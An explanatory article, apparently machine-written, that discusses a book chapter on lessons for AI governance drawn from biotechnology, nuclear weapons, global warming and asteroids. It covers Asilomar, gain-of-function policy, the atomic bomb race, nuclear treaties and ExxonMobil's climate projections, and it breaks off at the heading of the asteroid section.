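# "Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks" by Baum, de Neufville, Barrett and Ackerman

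## What does the chapter argue, and what can other risks teach about AI?

*Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* (2022) is a book chapter by Seth Baum, Robert de Neufville, Anthony Barrett and Gary Ackerman about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and how societies might respond to them. Because the study of AI risk is fairly new, the authors look for guidance in the history of four other risks that researchers know much more about: biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids.

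All four authors have ties to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an independent nonprofit think tank that Baum and Barrett founded in 2011. De Neufville was its director of communications and Ackerman a senior advisor. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event severe enough to greatly harm or destroy human civilization worldwide. Baum and Barrett give nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as examples in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (2017). A nuclear war whose smoke ruined harvests on several continents would meet the definition even if most people survived, but a flood that ruined one country would not.

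Baum had written about all four older risks before the chapter came out. His list of *Academic Publications* includes papers on the ethics of bioengineering, accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and using nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids, as well as a doctoral thesis on climate change.

The chapter is the fifth of ten in *The Global Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection that Maurizio Tinnirello, a scholar of international relations, edited for CRC Press. It covers pages 103 to 131, after chapters on the United Nations and on autonomous weapons. The peer-reviewed text came out on 24 April 2022. GCRI posted a summary by de Neufville while the book was in preparation.

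### The four likenesses and the four lessons

In GCRI's summary, *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, de Neufville explains that each comparison case shares a different trait with AI. Biotechnology, like AI, is risky but has many benefits. Its controversies, from the 1975 Asilomar conference to the dispute over gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities), show how one over AI could play out. Nuclear weapons matter to major military powers, as AI may, and the race to build the first bomb suggests what a race to build AI could be like. Global warming, like the risk from AI, comes in part from powerful corporations seeking profit, and the fossil fuel industry's attempts to play down the danger show one path AI companies could take. Asteroids are a risk of the highest severity, and policymakers learned to take them seriously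 despite a high "giggle factor", the tendency to laugh off a risk because it sounds like fiction.

None of the four matches AI on every trait. An asteroid has no manufacturer and no market, and a warming planet gives no army an advantage over its rivals. The comparison therefore works piece by piece. From the four histories taken together, the authors draw four general lessons:

- The extreme severity of a global risk may not be enough to make people act to reduce it.
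- Incentives and cultural and intellectual outlook influence how people see a risk, perhaps most strongly when its size is uncertain.
- The success of efforts to reduce a risk often depends on the support of people who stand to lose from those efforts.
- Wider social and political conditions often do much to shape both the risks and the responses to them.

GCRI presents the chapter as an example of why it studies several catastrophic risks together. One reason is to apply insight from one risk to another. In its plans for 2019, GCRI explained that social scientists had generally paid more attention to the older risks than to AI, and it named climate change research as an especially fruitful source of insight. The institute also wants to set priorities among risks, because donors' money and policymakers' attention are scarce and a step that lowers one risk can raise another. For example, nuclear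 power could reduce climate change but make nuclear war more likely, so somebody has to estimate which effect is larger. GCRI called this kind of comparison its "conceptual heart" and complained that funders almost always paid for work on single risks instead. The chapter's four lessons share insight across risks but do not rank AI against nuclear war or asteroids.

Few scholars have cited the chapter. The State University of New York's research portal lists two citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) include it in the references of *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against worrying about AI. Maas (2023), in *Advanced AI Governance*, a large literature review, includes an entry on how far other global risks prompted action, with the chapter's four cases as examples. *Information Systems Journal* published a two-page review of the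 whole book, *The global politics of artificial intelligence* (2024).

The most substantial discussion of the chapter is in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz credits the chapter with suggesting that rival AI powers might coexist in relative peace if each could credibly threaten to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure.

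### What a past case can show

A single historical case can show that something is possible, and a good account of it can explain how it happened. The chapter mostly claims no more than this about its individual cases. The bomb race shows what an AI race *could* be like, and the fossil fuel industry shows *one* path for companies. Planners can use such a case without knowing the odds, because it gives them a sequence of steps to watch for.

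The chapter's four cases can't show how often people neglect severe risks. To estimate that, a researcher would need to list severe risks without regard to what happened next, then count the neglected ones. One clear case of people ignoring a grave danger would be enough to prove the chapter's claim that severity may not be enough to make people act. But its claim that success often depends on the support of likely losers is about frequency, and four histories are thin evidence for that.

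The choice of cases adds to the difficulty, because anyone who picks a case for its likeness to AI has already decided which features of AI matter. A comparison with the fossil fuel industry puts corporate profit near the center of the problem. Maas catalogues dozens of other precedents, including electricity, and a writer who started from electricity might see AI mainly as a useful service that needs safety standards. Any choice of cases also carries a bias. All four histories come from a world in which the worst has not happened, because if an asteroid or a nuclear war had destroyed civilization, nobody would be left to make the comparison. The record may therefore make these dangers look more manageable than they were.

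Hindsight also distorts the record. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the American research organization RAND, recalls President Kennedy's prediction that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten states have ever acquired them, and one, South Africa, gave them up. Well-informed people at the time expected the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons to fail, but a reader who knows the outcome can easily assume they were bound to work.

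Scholars of the nuclear case raise similar worries about their own work. Hatz cites Toby Ord's point that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that the nuclear precedent is a sample of one with a possibly biased record. Scholars also disagree about what the case teaches, for instance about secrecy. Grace finds that the physicist Leó Szilárd had at best limited or ambiguous success in keeping fission research quiet. Ord stresses that Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can itself do harm by damaging deliberation inside organizations and the trust that cooperation needs.

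### A different set of cases

The RAND report gives a good idea of how much depends on the selection. Vermeer compares generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow parts of their governance for AI, and also because they differ from one another. He rates them on four traits that bear on governance:

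| Field | Dangerous to safety or security? | Dual-use? | Hard for newcomers to enter? | Physical parts that governments can control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The entry for genetic engineering under "dual-use" may surprise readers, because the term usually means able to serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Vermeer uses it to mean civilian and military uses, and he deliberately sets biological weapons aside. GCRI's biotechnology case includes gain-of-function research, where misuse is a large part of the worry. Two authors can therefore choose what sounds like the same case and find different similarities to AI.

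According to Vermeer, nuclear governance benefited from agreement about the danger and from a focus on fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems, which are physical things that outsiders could monitor. In 2024 he saw no comparable consensus on AI's risks, and AI's end products are code, user interfaces and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) rather than physical things. Commercial uses have also driven AI's development, whereas military uses dominated the debate over nuclear governance.

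The Internet flourished with much less government control. The US government paid for early research, then left technical standards to private bodies that worked through open discussion. But the Internet's designers saw no overt risk to human safety at the start, while people have worried about such risks from AI since its beginnings. Vermeer wants anyone who recommends the Internet model for AI to explain how it would deal with those risks.

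Vermeer uses encryption as a cautionary example. American officials classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. In 1979 the National Security Agency began talks with academics that led to agreement on what the government could legitimately review, and the system worked for a time. The agreement collapsed after banks, online shops and hospitals came to need secure communication and officials failed to keep the private sector involved. Determined users obtained strong encryption despite the export restrictions. The weaker products that American firms made for export left security holes, and researchers were still finding related flaws in 2023. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the spread of software or model weights.

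Vermeer finds a more hopeful, though conditional, precedent in genetic engineering. In the 1970s a fairly small community of biologists observed a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt, on certain experiments. They shared a view of the risk and limited the discussion to technical safety questions. Later calls to halt editing human embryos involved many more people and ran into ethical disagreements. Laws on clinical trials and laboratory work also gave regulators authority over genetic engineering that they lack over AI. Vermeer infers that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks.

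He writes that AI "is like all these examples, and none of them," so his advice depends on how AI turns out. If AI proves dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks for military misuse, might suit it. If AI poses little danger, the Internet may be the better guide. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, he prefers the geneticists' reliance on shared norms and trusted institutions to aggressive controls.

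Vermeer and Baum et al. both draw on nuclear technology and biotechnology but reach different conclusions. Vermeer stresses shared norms, the difficulty of governing things without physical form, and partnership between government and business, while Baum et al. stress perception, incentives and political support. In *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), Beard and Bronson conclude from the history of existential risk that people need to reinforce key messages, model extreme scenarios, manage the pace of science and publish the findings. In *Planet in Peril* (2022), Bess puts AI beside climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and concludes that planetary dangers need strategies and instruments on the same scale.

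Much of this variety is harmless, because someone who asks why people ignored a warning should expect a different answer from someone who asks which controls worked, even if both study the same history. But the variety is a reason not to treat any short list, including GCRI's, as the definitive lessons of the past.

### Agreement among unlike cases

The chapter's best defense is that it draws on several analogies. A single analogy fails if AI differs in the respect that matters. But if the same pattern appears in the histories of nuclear weapons, global warming, biotechnology and asteroids, the peculiarities of any one of them cannot explain it. The pattern more plausibly comes from how people and governments respond to danger in general, so AI could follow it without closely resembling any of the four.

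If a pattern had an even chance of appearing in any one history by accident, it would appear in all four of four independent histories only one time in sixteen. But that figure assumes that nobody chose the histories because they showed the pattern, and that the histories did not influence one another. Neither assumption is safe here, because the same four people selected and interpreted all the cases, and much of each history took place within the politics of one country, the United States.

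Encryption is a useful outside check because the GCRI authors did not choose it. According to Vermeer, the controls worked while academics and firms accepted them and failed once they did not, which is close to what we would expect from the chapter's lesson about people who stand to lose. Agreement among cases adds much less support to the lesson about wider social and political conditions, because that lesson is so general that it is hard to think of a history that would contradict it.

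Hatz offers another defense of historical comparison, arguing that it can be useful even when the cases are not closely alike and people disagree about them. Old cases can supply concepts such as deterrence, make ambitious proposals thinkable, and warn against measures that will not transfer. A mismatch can also be informative. For example, scholars who examined the idea of an "IAEA for AI" found that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material, so several turned to the advanced chips that AI developers need, which inspectors might be able to count.

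## What do biotechnology and nuclear weapons show about restraint and racing?

Scientists recognized the dangers of gene splicing and the atomic bomb while they were still developing them. In the 1970s, biologists paused some of their experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. In the 1940s, physicists raced to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one. The chapter presents both histories as examples of how AI development could go.

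### The 1974 moratorium

The biologists' worry began in 1971 with an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. Berg was preparing to splice foreign genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. That June, Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him to object (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Part of the plan would have put the virus's genes into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work.

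Splicing soon became much easier. In 1972 researchers found that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA to leave "sticky" ends, which join to any other DNA cut the same way. When Herbert Boyer described the first results at a conference in June 1973, the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

In July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They admitted that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would sacrifice some worthwhile research.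 They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to have guidelines drawn up, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The moratorium was therefore narrow, and everyone knew when they would next discuss it. According to Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, scientists observed it universally.

### What Asilomar agreed

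About 150 molecular biologists, some 90 of them American, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They had almost no data on the hazards. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the strength of the containment matched the estimated risk, and that precautions should be strictest at the start. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* describes four levels:

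| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that don't normally exchange genes, with no sign of added danger | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting animal virus genes into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs from drifting out, weakened host organisms |
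| High | Work that could produce a severely harmful organism | Air locks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested hosts |

The participants wanted some experiments deferred altogether. These included splicing DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, splicing toxin genes, and growing more than ten liters of any culture that could make a harmful product.

The meeting's most original idea was to use weakened hosts, bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes strains that needed nutrients rare in nature and were vulnerable to sunlight and bile.

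An NIH committee began turning these recommendations into rules the day after the conference ended. It debated three versions, and NIH also heard from lawyers, ethicists and consumer advocates. As NIH (1976) noted when it released the guidelines that June, they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They assigned each kind of experiment one of four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary hospital laboratory (P1) to airtight cabinets with glove ports (P4), and one of three levels of biological containment. Any institution that took NIH money for this work had to comply, and other federal agencies adopted the same rules. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, but none reached the floor of either chamber, so no federal law ever bound private companies, though many complied voluntarily. From 1978 NIH gradually loosened the rules as evidence of safety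 accumulated.

### What Asilomar left out

The Asilomar organizers kept biological weapons off the agenda. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), they knew many participants were worried about weapons, but they feared an alarmist overreaction and argued that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered the matter. That treaty came into force only a month after the meeting, and the Soviet Union went on to violate it on a large scale. Berg had drawn up the final invitation list himself. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* notes that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist and expert on biological warfare, wasn't there.

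The conference also left out the ethics of engineering plants, animals and people. Berg and Singer write that the organizers did this deliberately, partly for lack of time and partly because such uses seemed remote. But the historian Susan Wright, whom the campaign group Biosafety Now quotes in *spineless again*, calls the conference "inherently political" and thinks its purpose was to support a decision already made in favor of voluntary controls. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) reports Shobita Parthasarathy's argument that the meeting may have made it harder for scientists to consider the concerns of the public around the world.

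The public soon took up the subject anyway. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few additions. Their conclusion was close to the scientists', which weakens the argument that outsiders were bound to panic.

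Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to stop and then follow common rules, but weak evidence that such rules could contain a global catastrophic risk. As signs of its success, Berg and Singer point to millions of later experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and to guidelines that relaxed as knowledge grew. But the safety record can't show that the precautions worked, because the feared organisms seem not to have been dangerous. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2015) considers what would have happened if they had been. She imagines an organism that escapes about once a month and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but would delay the destruction of civilization by only about a month if the organism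 were capable of it. The weakened bacteria also turned out to be hardier than their makers believed.

### The dispute over gain-of-function research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. The natural virus rarely passes from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Supporters argued that the work would show which mutations to watch for in the wild. Opponents feared an accident, or that somebody would use the published methods to start a pandemic.

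An American advisory board first asked the journals to withhold details, then approved revised papers, which appeared in 2012. Influenza researchers announced a voluntary pause that was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS viruses. It ended the funding pause in December 2017 and began to review risky proposals one at a time. The argument over whether the Covid-19 virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan later made the subject much more partisan.

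The strictest rules are newer than the GCRI chapter. A broader oversight policy from 2024 was about to take effect when President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, his order covered work that makes a disease-causing agent more harmful or more transmissible and that could have serious consequences for society. NIH began suspending projects, but the White House missed its deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay.

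The policy finally came out in July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and for some research abroad. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that the policy judges experiments by their possible consequences, whereas earlier rules used a limited list of pathogens. Researchers, their institutions and the funding agencies must each attest that a project falls outside the ban, and an independent body will review doubtful cases, according to the official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 120 days to publish detailed rules and kept suspect projects on hold until they did. Infectious disease experts object that the ban could leave the country less prepared for the next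 outbreak, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

### Why the first agreement was easier

Part of the answer is technical. Most biologists in 1975 wanted to copy and study genes, which they could do in a weakened bacterium. But a virologist studying what makes a virus spread often needs one that can spread, so weakening it can defeat the purpose of the experiment.

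Scientists also had less to lose from the moratorium than from a ban on gain-of-function funding. The moratorium delayed their work by some months, and they expected to resume it. They hoped to avoid legislation by restraining themselves, and they wrote the first rules. A funding ban could end a virologist's line of research, and in 2025 and 2026 the pressure came from politicians and outside critics. This fits the chapter's lesson that success often depends on the support of people who stand to lose.

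Evidence could also settle the first dispute. Experts agreed in 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless, and regulators could act on that. Evidence can't settle the second dispute in the same way, because a pandemic from a laboratory would be a rare and enormous event, and we learn little about the risk from ten years without one.

Commercial money is a more doubtful explanation. The South Seattle Emerald article argues that a boom in biotechnology investment made researchers secretive, and that Asilomar probably couldn't be repeated now. However, *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of biotechnology around Boston, finds that academics resented local regulation, while companies welcomed it because they and their backers valued predictability. Public agencies also fund much of the disputed work on viruses, so profit can't be the main reason for that dispute.

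### Biotechnology and AI

Grace compared Asilomar with work on AI safety in 2015 and found that in both cases the risk was new, the arguments were speculative, and some mistakes might be too damaging to learn from. She also found that eminent biologists led the effort at Asilomar, while AI researchers rarely led safety work in their own field, and that the biologists faced immediate risks, while AI safety researchers were preparing for distant ones. Both differences have since narrowed. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) described prominent AI developers as advocates of global regulation, and some of the dangers they warned about are no longer distant.

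The comparison is weakest on enforcement. NIH could attach conditions to its grants in 1976, and the 2026 ban also works through federal funding. Nobody has that power over the leading AI companies, which raise money from investors around the world. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, cites estimates of up to $9 trillion in capital spending over five years. He also counts perhaps five companies in the race, a dozen at most, and only hundreds of elite engineers and data scientists. So a pause in frontier AI development may require no more people to agree than Asilomar did. But AI executives would risk their companies' value, whereas the biologists mainly gave up time and scientific credit.

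Containment is also harder to reconcile with the purpose of AI than with that of biotechnology. A weakened bacterium was still useful inside a sealed laboratory, whereas an AI company makes much of its money by connecting its models to the public's questions, files and software. The two fields now also overlap. The 2026 biology policy sets up a group of federal agencies to monitor AI in the life sciences but doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

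### The race for the first atomic bomb

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realized that a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to warn that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The American effort began as a small committee and became the Manhattan Project in 1942, after British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible.

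The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, because Germany had excellent physicists, a head start and access to uranium. But in 1942, as the American program was expanding, German officials decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept the work to a modest research program. The Americans didn't know that Germany had largely dropped out, and they kept racing it for the next two years.

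They found out late in 1944. That November, the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies to investigate German science, captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, left when he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. Rotblat later recalled that many were curious to see whether the bomb would work, others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. Officials had spent enormous sums and were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The first test took place in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and the United States used two bombs against Japan in August.

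A race can therefore be driven by a mistaken belief about the rival and continue after the reason for starting it is gone. Secrecy makes the mistake harder to correct, since each side hides the facts that might reassure the other. Meanwhile, the project acquires new purposes and people whose work depends on it. By the time the Americans learned they had been wrong about their rival, abandoning the bomb would have required a deliberate decision that nobody in charge wanted to make. That decision might have been easier if they had agreed in advance what evidence would make them stop.

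Something similar could happen with AI. Ferguson thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerated the importance of AI in the American bombing of Iran in 2026, but still frightened America's adversaries. Rivals have better information now than in 1942, because anyone can test a released model. But they know much less about unreleased models and military systems, so false beliefs about those could last longer.

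### Two kinds of nuclear treaty

The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946 under the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union would not accept strict inspections and penalties, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was less ambitious. It recognizes the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. The other members accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Almost every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

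Many governments lost patience with the five and negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. It bans the weapons for everyone. More than 70 countries have joined, but no nuclear-armed state has.

The contrast between the two treaties supports Trager's observation that arms control rarely happens when it limits the power of the powerful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five recognized nuclear states keep their weapons and gave them a reason to stop others from getting any. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons would require them to give up those weapons, and so far it binds only countries that had none. It may still strengthen the stigma against nuclear weapons, but it hasn't eliminated any warheads. The older treaty has a drawback too, because the five still have their arsenals more than half a century after promising to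 negotiate disarmament.

New START, which capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier. Ferguson puts the world's total at about 12,300 warheads and says it is rising as China expands its arsenal.

### Can nuclear arms control work for AI?

Ferguson argues that the United States and China should negotiate limits on AI now. He compares the American lead to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. His main example is Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic that can find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. He writes that China has reason to fear such a system and might respond by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, where factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. In the Cold War, the Soviet Union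 would not discuss limits until it had caught up, and agreements came only in the 1970s. Ferguson thinks China should not wait, because its weakness leaves it open to attack. He wants the two countries to agree on arms control, then use their joint lead to keep models like Mythos from spreading, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts the spread of nuclear weapons.

One objection to Ferguson's argument rests on a figure he cites. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and expected other developers, including makers of models that anyone can download, to match it within six to 18 months. The earliest date in that range was October. The nuclear treaty had decades to work because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. A trained model is a file, so once somebody publishes it, two governments can't take back the copies, even if they get on well. The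 Soviet precedent also weakens Ferguson's argument, because a country that is behind may prefer to catch up before it accepts limits that could lock in its disadvantage.

An agreement on AI is even harder because private companies do most of the leading work. Governments ran the early bomb programs, so a government that signed a treaty could order its own laboratories to obey. With AI, Washington would first have to bind firms that compete with one another. Ferguson recognizes this and also calls for a binding agreement among the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

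The nuclear model fits hardware better than software. Trager argues that the software for autonomous weapons spreads easily by copying, but that building swarms of them may take the resources of a large state or company. He suggests letting a few powers keep the technology while they police its spread and guarantee the security of countries that do without it. For advanced AI, the scarce input is specialized chips, which China still can't make cheaply in large numbers. Controls on chips could slow the training of new models and limit how many copies a rival can run, but they would do little about a dangerous model already in circulation that runs on ordinary machines.

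## What do global warming and asteroids show about how warnings are received?

Biologists could act on their own warning in 1974 because they ran the laboratories it concerned. Climate scientists and astronomers had to persuade legislators, companies and the public. Oil companies spent decades disputing global warming, although some of their own scientists had predicted it. Politicians at first laughed at the danger from asteroids but later funded a search that has found most of the large ones.

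### What ExxonMobil's scientists predicted

The main American oil and gas trade association knew by the 1950s that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet, according to *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, Science, 2023). The coal industry knew by the 1960s, and Ford and General Motors by the 1970s. Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999, left the largest public collection of warming forecasts.

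The three researchers went through 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications. Twelve of these, dating from 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 temperature projections. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

Supran and his colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. They first compared the warming per decade. But a good climate model will still miss if its user guesses wrong about future emissions, so they also calculated how much warming each projection implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

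implied warming = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in the heating effect of human activity in watts per square meter, and 3.7 is the heating effect of doubled carbon dioxide. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero. Ten of the 16 projections passed on warming per decade and 12 passed on implied warming. If each graph or table is counted once, however many emissions scenarios it showed, ten of 12 passed on warming per decade and nine of 12 on implied warming. The pass rates range from 63% to 83%.

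A forecast with wide error bars passes this kind of test more easily, so the researchers also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one no better than predicting no warming scores zero. The 16 projections averaged 67%, compared with 69% for academic and government models of the period. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for the independent models.

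### What the company told the public

A 1988 internal memo described Exxon's public position as to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or more often, sheer speculation." Supran and colleagues set several such statements against the company's own research:

| Subject | Company research | Public statement |
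|---|---|---|
| Effect of more carbon dioxide | A 1982 projection implied 1.3°C more warming at 600 parts per million than at 450 | In 2015 chief executive Rex Tillerson said nobody really knew the difference because the models weren't good enough |
| A coming ice age | A 1977 briefing for management foresaw the hottest Earth in at least 150,000 years | A 2001 press release recalled that people in the 1970s had worried about global cooling |
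| When human influence would show | Reports from 1979 to 1985 pointed to about the year 2000 | In 2004 the company said that uncertainty still limited judgments about the human role |

ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. Borenstein and Bussewitz (2023), in *Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be*, quote its spokesman, Todd Spitler, as saying that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists. He accused critics of recasting "well intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign. Scientific American reported that he also pointed to more than 50 peer-reviewed papers the company had made public. In 2019 the company won a New York trial over claims that it had misled people about climate change, according to *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*.

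Spitler is right that much of the research wasn't secret, since five of the 12 documents with projections were peer-reviewed publications. But his reply doesn't explain why executives publicly dismissed models like the ones their own scientists used. Donald Wuebbles, an atmospheric scientist who worked with Exxon-funded researchers in the 1980s, told Borenstein and Bussewitz that the company knew what was happening while it paid people to spread misinformation.

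Supran and his colleagues aren't neutral either. Two of them have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell off fossil fuel shares, and the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for their study. Their views may have influenced which quotations they chose, but anyone can check their scores against the original graphs and the temperature record.

### How paid doubt delays action

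Baum had studied this method before the chapter came out, in a 2018 paper on AI that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute introduces in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*. He traces it to the tobacco companies of the 1950s, which could delay regulation without proving that cigarettes were safe, by persuading officials and the public that the science was unsettled. Other industries later did the same over acid rain, toxic chemicals and global warming.

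The method works because some of the uncertainty is real. Climate scientists in the 1980s disagreed about how fast the planet would warm, and a company could present that disagreement as doubt about whether it would warm at all. Exxon's projections had a margin of error of about 21%, close to the 16% for independent academics' projections, and none of its scientists suggested there would be no human-caused warming. If officials demand proof before they regulate, every open question becomes a reason to wait while the company keeps selling its product.

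People who already dislike government regulation are also receptive to doubt, because they have reason to hope that a problem requiring more regulation isn't real. A skeptical expert lets them reject the problem without rejecting science. Baum warns that correct information alone often fails to change people's minds on contested subjects. We would expect this from the chapter's second lesson, on incentives and outlook.

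Nobody can say how many years the industry's campaign delayed climate policy. Even if every oil company had been candid, cutting emissions would have been expensive and would have required rival countries to cooperate.

### Could the same happen with AI?

Baum's 2018 paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He calls skepticism "politicized" when somebody voices it in public for a purpose other than understanding the subject. He found only hints of this. Skeptics weren't running advertising campaigns, and much of the debate was polite and took place in academic journals. Of 45 projects to build AI that could reason across many subjects, only two dismissed the risks. He suspected that some academics played down superintelligence to protect their field, which had lost funding in the 1970s after its early predictions failed. He also noted skeptical remarks by Mark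 Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company, though he couldn't show their motives.

If AI companies took up the method, Baum expected it to work even better than it had for tobacco and oil. Many of the people who best understand AI also build it, whereas the agronomists who grew tobacco were not in charge of cancer research. AI companies would also face less settled science, because the basic physics of global warming can be demonstrated in a laboratory and there is no comparable theory of intelligence. Some of these companies also run the search engines and social networks where people get their news.

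Baum thinks much of the skepticism about superintelligence is honest rather than serving industry, and he allows that it may be correct. He also points out that a company could try to avoid regulation by expressing concern, much as polluters advertise concern for the environment. So the public warnings some AI executives have given don't establish their motives.

Motives are hard to judge from outside. The ExxonMobil case is unusually clear because researchers could compare the company's internal documents with its public statements. To judge an AI company's motives in the same way, researchers would need to compare its private safety findings with what its executives tell legislators. Without that evidence, people who accuse a skeptic of bad faith risk silencing someone honest.

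### How asteroids stopped being a joke

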